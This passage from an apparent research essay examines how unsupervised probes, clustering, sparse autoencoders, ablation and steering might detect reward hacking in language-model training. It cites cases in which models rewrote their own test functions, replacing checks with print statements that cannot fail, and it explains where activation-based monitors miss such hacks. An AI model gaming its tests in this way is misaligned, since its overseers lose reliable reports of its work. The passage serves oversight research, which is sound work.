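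The researchers therefore tested what training does find by adding the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. K-means, many runs of CCS and a method based on the direction of greatest variation then separated the prompts by the added word. Accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance (50%).

In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the review, with her opinion assigned at random. The methods now predicted Alice's opinion. The reviews still formed smaller groups within each of Alice's opinions, so the distinction the researchers wanted was present but less prominent. It is less clear that the model was tracking Alice's beliefs, because, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, the probe may only have detected whether the word in her opinion matched the word in the answer. In a subtler test,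 examples showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies. Almost half the CCS runs followed her, but k-means mostly remained accurate.

Later research has not solved the problem. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that removing the most prominent feature is not enough, because the next most prominent one need not be knowledge either. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets in which another feature was more prominent than truth, the classes were unbalanced, or some questions had no clear answer. No method was reliable on any of these challenges, and combining methods helped only partly. A search for hacks in a live training run may well face all three, since hacks can be less prominent than the topic, rare, and open to dispute.

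A classifier that changes with the random seed or with irrelevant wording in the prompt may have learned the wrong distinction. Analysts can also add a random marker to half the trajectories in a testbed and check whether the method still finds a known exploit. If the clusters reflect the marker instead, subtracting each half's average activation from the activations in that half and clustering again may reveal the exploit. With real data, however, the analyst first has to identify the irrelevant feature that the clusters reflect.

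### Representing, considering and carrying out an exploit

A model may represent an exploit only because the prompt describes it, because it considers the exploit and rejects it, or because it carries the exploit out. These cases share much of their vocabulary and probably some of their activations. RET's groups even mixed exploit planning with legitimate format checks.

A feature that is active mainly on the prompt, in hacked and honest attempts alike, probably reflects the description in the prompt. To distinguish considering an exploit from carrying it out, an analyst also needs to examine responses that considered the exploit and rejected it. Suppose that out of 1,000 responses, 50 carry out an exploit, 150 consider it but solve the problem honestly, and 800 do neither. A feature is active in 90% of the first group, 85% of the second and 5% of the third. An analyst who compares only the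 first and third groups will conclude that the feature detects hacking very well. But across all the responses, the feature is active in 45 hacked responses and about 168 honest ones, so only about a fifth of the responses it flags are hacks.

An attempt at reward hacking may also fail. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models on programming problems and allowed them to rewrite the function that tested their code, without prompting them to do so. In roughly the first ten training steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but their own solutions failed checks they had included. They then mostly tried to solve the problems. After about step 25 they returned to rewriting the tests, replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail. Because the early attempts earned little reward, a search for features that accompany high reward would probably miss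 them, even though this is when a developer would most like to notice the behaviour.

### Present information and used information

Information can be present in a model's activations without affecting what the model does. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations from features of the model. In its example, a model's two inputs always lie on a complicated curve, but the model treats them as independent. An analyst could find the curve in the activations and mistake it for something the model uses. Similarly, if problems with weak tests share a writing style, the activations will reflect that style whether or not the model detects that the tests are weak. One of the post's authors agreed in the comments that the post's argument against studying activations is not conclusive.

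A probe can also succeed by memorising. In a space of $m$ dimensions, a linear probe can normally fit any labels for up to $m+1$ training examples, or 2,881 for GPT-OSS-20B. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a control task. The researcher gives each word a random label, trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels, and subtracts its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. For reward hacking, the researcher could give each programming problem a random label and test the probe on new attempts at the same problems. A probe that scores 95% on hacking and 90% on the random labels may mostly be recognising problems. If the scores are 95% and 55%, memorising is a less likely explanation, but the model may still not use the information the probe detects.

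Removal experiments address use more directly. To remove a direction $d$ of length one from an activation $h$, researchers compute

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d.$$

Removing the direction $d = (1,0)$ from the representation $h = (3,4)$ leaves $(0,4)$. If the model hacks less often after this removal, but not after an equally large removal along another direction, then $d$ was probably contributing to the hacking.

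When testing the effect of removing features, the choice of comparison features matters. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) studied features that were active on 14% to 31% of tokens, while the median feature was active on fewer than 0.5%. Randomly chosen features would mostly have been inactive, so removing them would have changed little whatever they represented. The study therefore also used a comparison set of random features that were active about as often and as strongly as the ones it studied.

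A direction can vary a lot in a model's activations and still have little effect on its output. The survey describes a direction that had the highest variance at one point in a model but no effect on the output after the first token. An SAE still used 593 features to represent it. Gurnee and colleagues split concept vectors into a part based on its effect on the model's output and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 6% to 7% of the variation, but swapping it for another concept's brought that concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. K-means clusters by squared distance, so it would mostly group vectors like these by the remainder.

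The effect of removing an SAE feature can also depend on the particular SAE. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) matched features from vision-model SAEs trained with different random seeds. In three settings, the effect of removal carried over for 54, 230 and 356 of 512 matched pairs. It carried over for none of 4,608 randomly matched pairs, so the successes were not chance. An analyst would still benefit from repeating a removal with a second SAE.

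If the model keeps hacking after a direction is removed, it may not have used that direction, or it may have the same information elsewhere.

### What steering proves

Steering tests whether a direction can produce a behaviour. If adding a direction makes a model hack problems it would otherwise have solved honestly, the direction is sufficient to cause hacking at that strength and in that context, but the model may normally hack through a different mechanism. Steering with the "provocative" feature, for example, could make a model misbehave in ways that had little obvious connection with the original failure.

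Strong steering makes this problem worse. If hacked responses are on average 2 units further along a direction than honest ones, adding 20 units puts the model in a state it may never reach by itself. A better experiment takes a hacked and an honest attempt at the same problem and transfers only the natural difference along $d$:

$$h_{\text{honest}} \rightarrow h_{\text{honest}} + \big((h_{\text{hack}} - h_{\text{honest}})\cdot d\big)\,d.$$

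If this change turns the honest attempt into a hack, and the reverse change turns the hacked attempt into an honest one, the evidence that the model normally uses the direction is much stronger.

Successful editing doesn't show that a direction is one of the model's own units either. Korznikov and colleagues could use their restricted SAEs to change the country a model associated with a city, without changing the language, about as well as they could with fully trained SAEs. But the survey reports that an SAE with fixed random directions did markedly worse in a harder test on GPT-2 small, where researchers had to reproduce the effect of a changed prompt by editing only a few features.

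The direction that detects a behaviour best may also be a poor one for steering, as StefanHex, in *StefanHex's Shortform*, explains for the case of truth. Suppose hacking adds $(1,0)$ to the average activation, and the two coordinates otherwise vary equally, with a correlation of 0.8. Under standard assumptions, the best linear detector points along

$$\Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.8\end{pmatrix},$$

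where $\Sigma$ describes how the coordinates vary together. Subtracting part of the second coordinate cancels much of the noise in the first. Steering along this direction would also lower the second coordinate, which has nothing to do with hacking. The difference between the averages, $(1,0)$, is a better choice for steering. So if steering with a probe's direction fails, the model may still use the information that the probe detected.

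### Hacks without a representation of their own

The opposite error is to find no suspicious group and conclude that the model is not hacking. If activations have the same distribution in hacked and honest attempts, no method that reads only the activations can do better than chance. This can happen when the model has no information about the fact that makes its action a hack. If two agents run `git log` after reading identical text, and only one project's history contains the fix, their activations will be identical until the output arrives. A model that misinterprets a task and passes because the tests are weak may also represent its work as an ordinary solution.

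A model may have no reason to make a distinction that is obvious in the text. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested a label-free method on pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method was not told about this preference, and with Llama 70B it did no better than guessing. The model could surely recognise the word "sun", but had no reason to connect it with quality. A reward that depends on an arbitrary detail of an answer could create the same problem.

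Rare hacks may also lack their own feature in an SAE. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs they tested explained 71% of the variation but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth recovered 43%.

Once some cases of a hack have been confirmed, a probe trained on labelled examples can help explain why an unsupervised search missed it. If the probe recognises the hack on new problems, the model represents the difference between hacking and not hacking, but the search did not find it. If the probe fails too, the difference may be absent from that layer or too complex for a linear probe. In the chess study, probes performed relatively poorly on six of 15 strategic concepts, and SAEs did worst on the same concepts. An exploit that nobody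 has found yet has no labels for training such a probe, so an unsuccessful search cannot rule it out.

### When internal structure deserves more trust

Internal structure is most trustworthy when the model represents the exploit differently from honest work, and when differences in topic and style cannot explain the result. Wu and Tang's experiments come close to meeting these conditions. They wrote pairs of sentences, none about programming, in which only one sentence expressed an illegitimate shortcut. They averaged the difference in activations over 60 pairs to get a "shortcut" direction, then measured how far the models' programming attempts lay along it.

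This direction separated hacked attempts from the others with an AUC of 0.97. Control directions for verbosity, formality and code style reached only 0.51 to 0.57. The average shortcut score rose during training when the models could rewrite the tests and stayed stable when they could not. The direction hardly changed during training, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 between before and after, so a shift in the measure does not explain the rise.

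The direction came from ordinary sentences, so it could not have been fitted to this exploit's vocabulary. However, most successful hacks came late in training, so if the AUC combines attempts from the whole run, part of the separation may come from differences between early and late training. Comparing attempts at the same problem and training step would remove this doubt. A simple search for rewritten test functions would also have found the exploit.

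Wu and Tang chose the concept of a shortcut in advance, so they did not discover it without supervision. A similar direction might reveal an unlisted exploit if the model represents that exploit as a shortcut, but their directions for deception and evaluation awareness tracked hacking less closely than the shortcut direction did. They report that removing the shortcut direction during generation suppressed hacking less robustly than using the score as a penalty during training. The models may therefore have been able to hack without relying on that direction.
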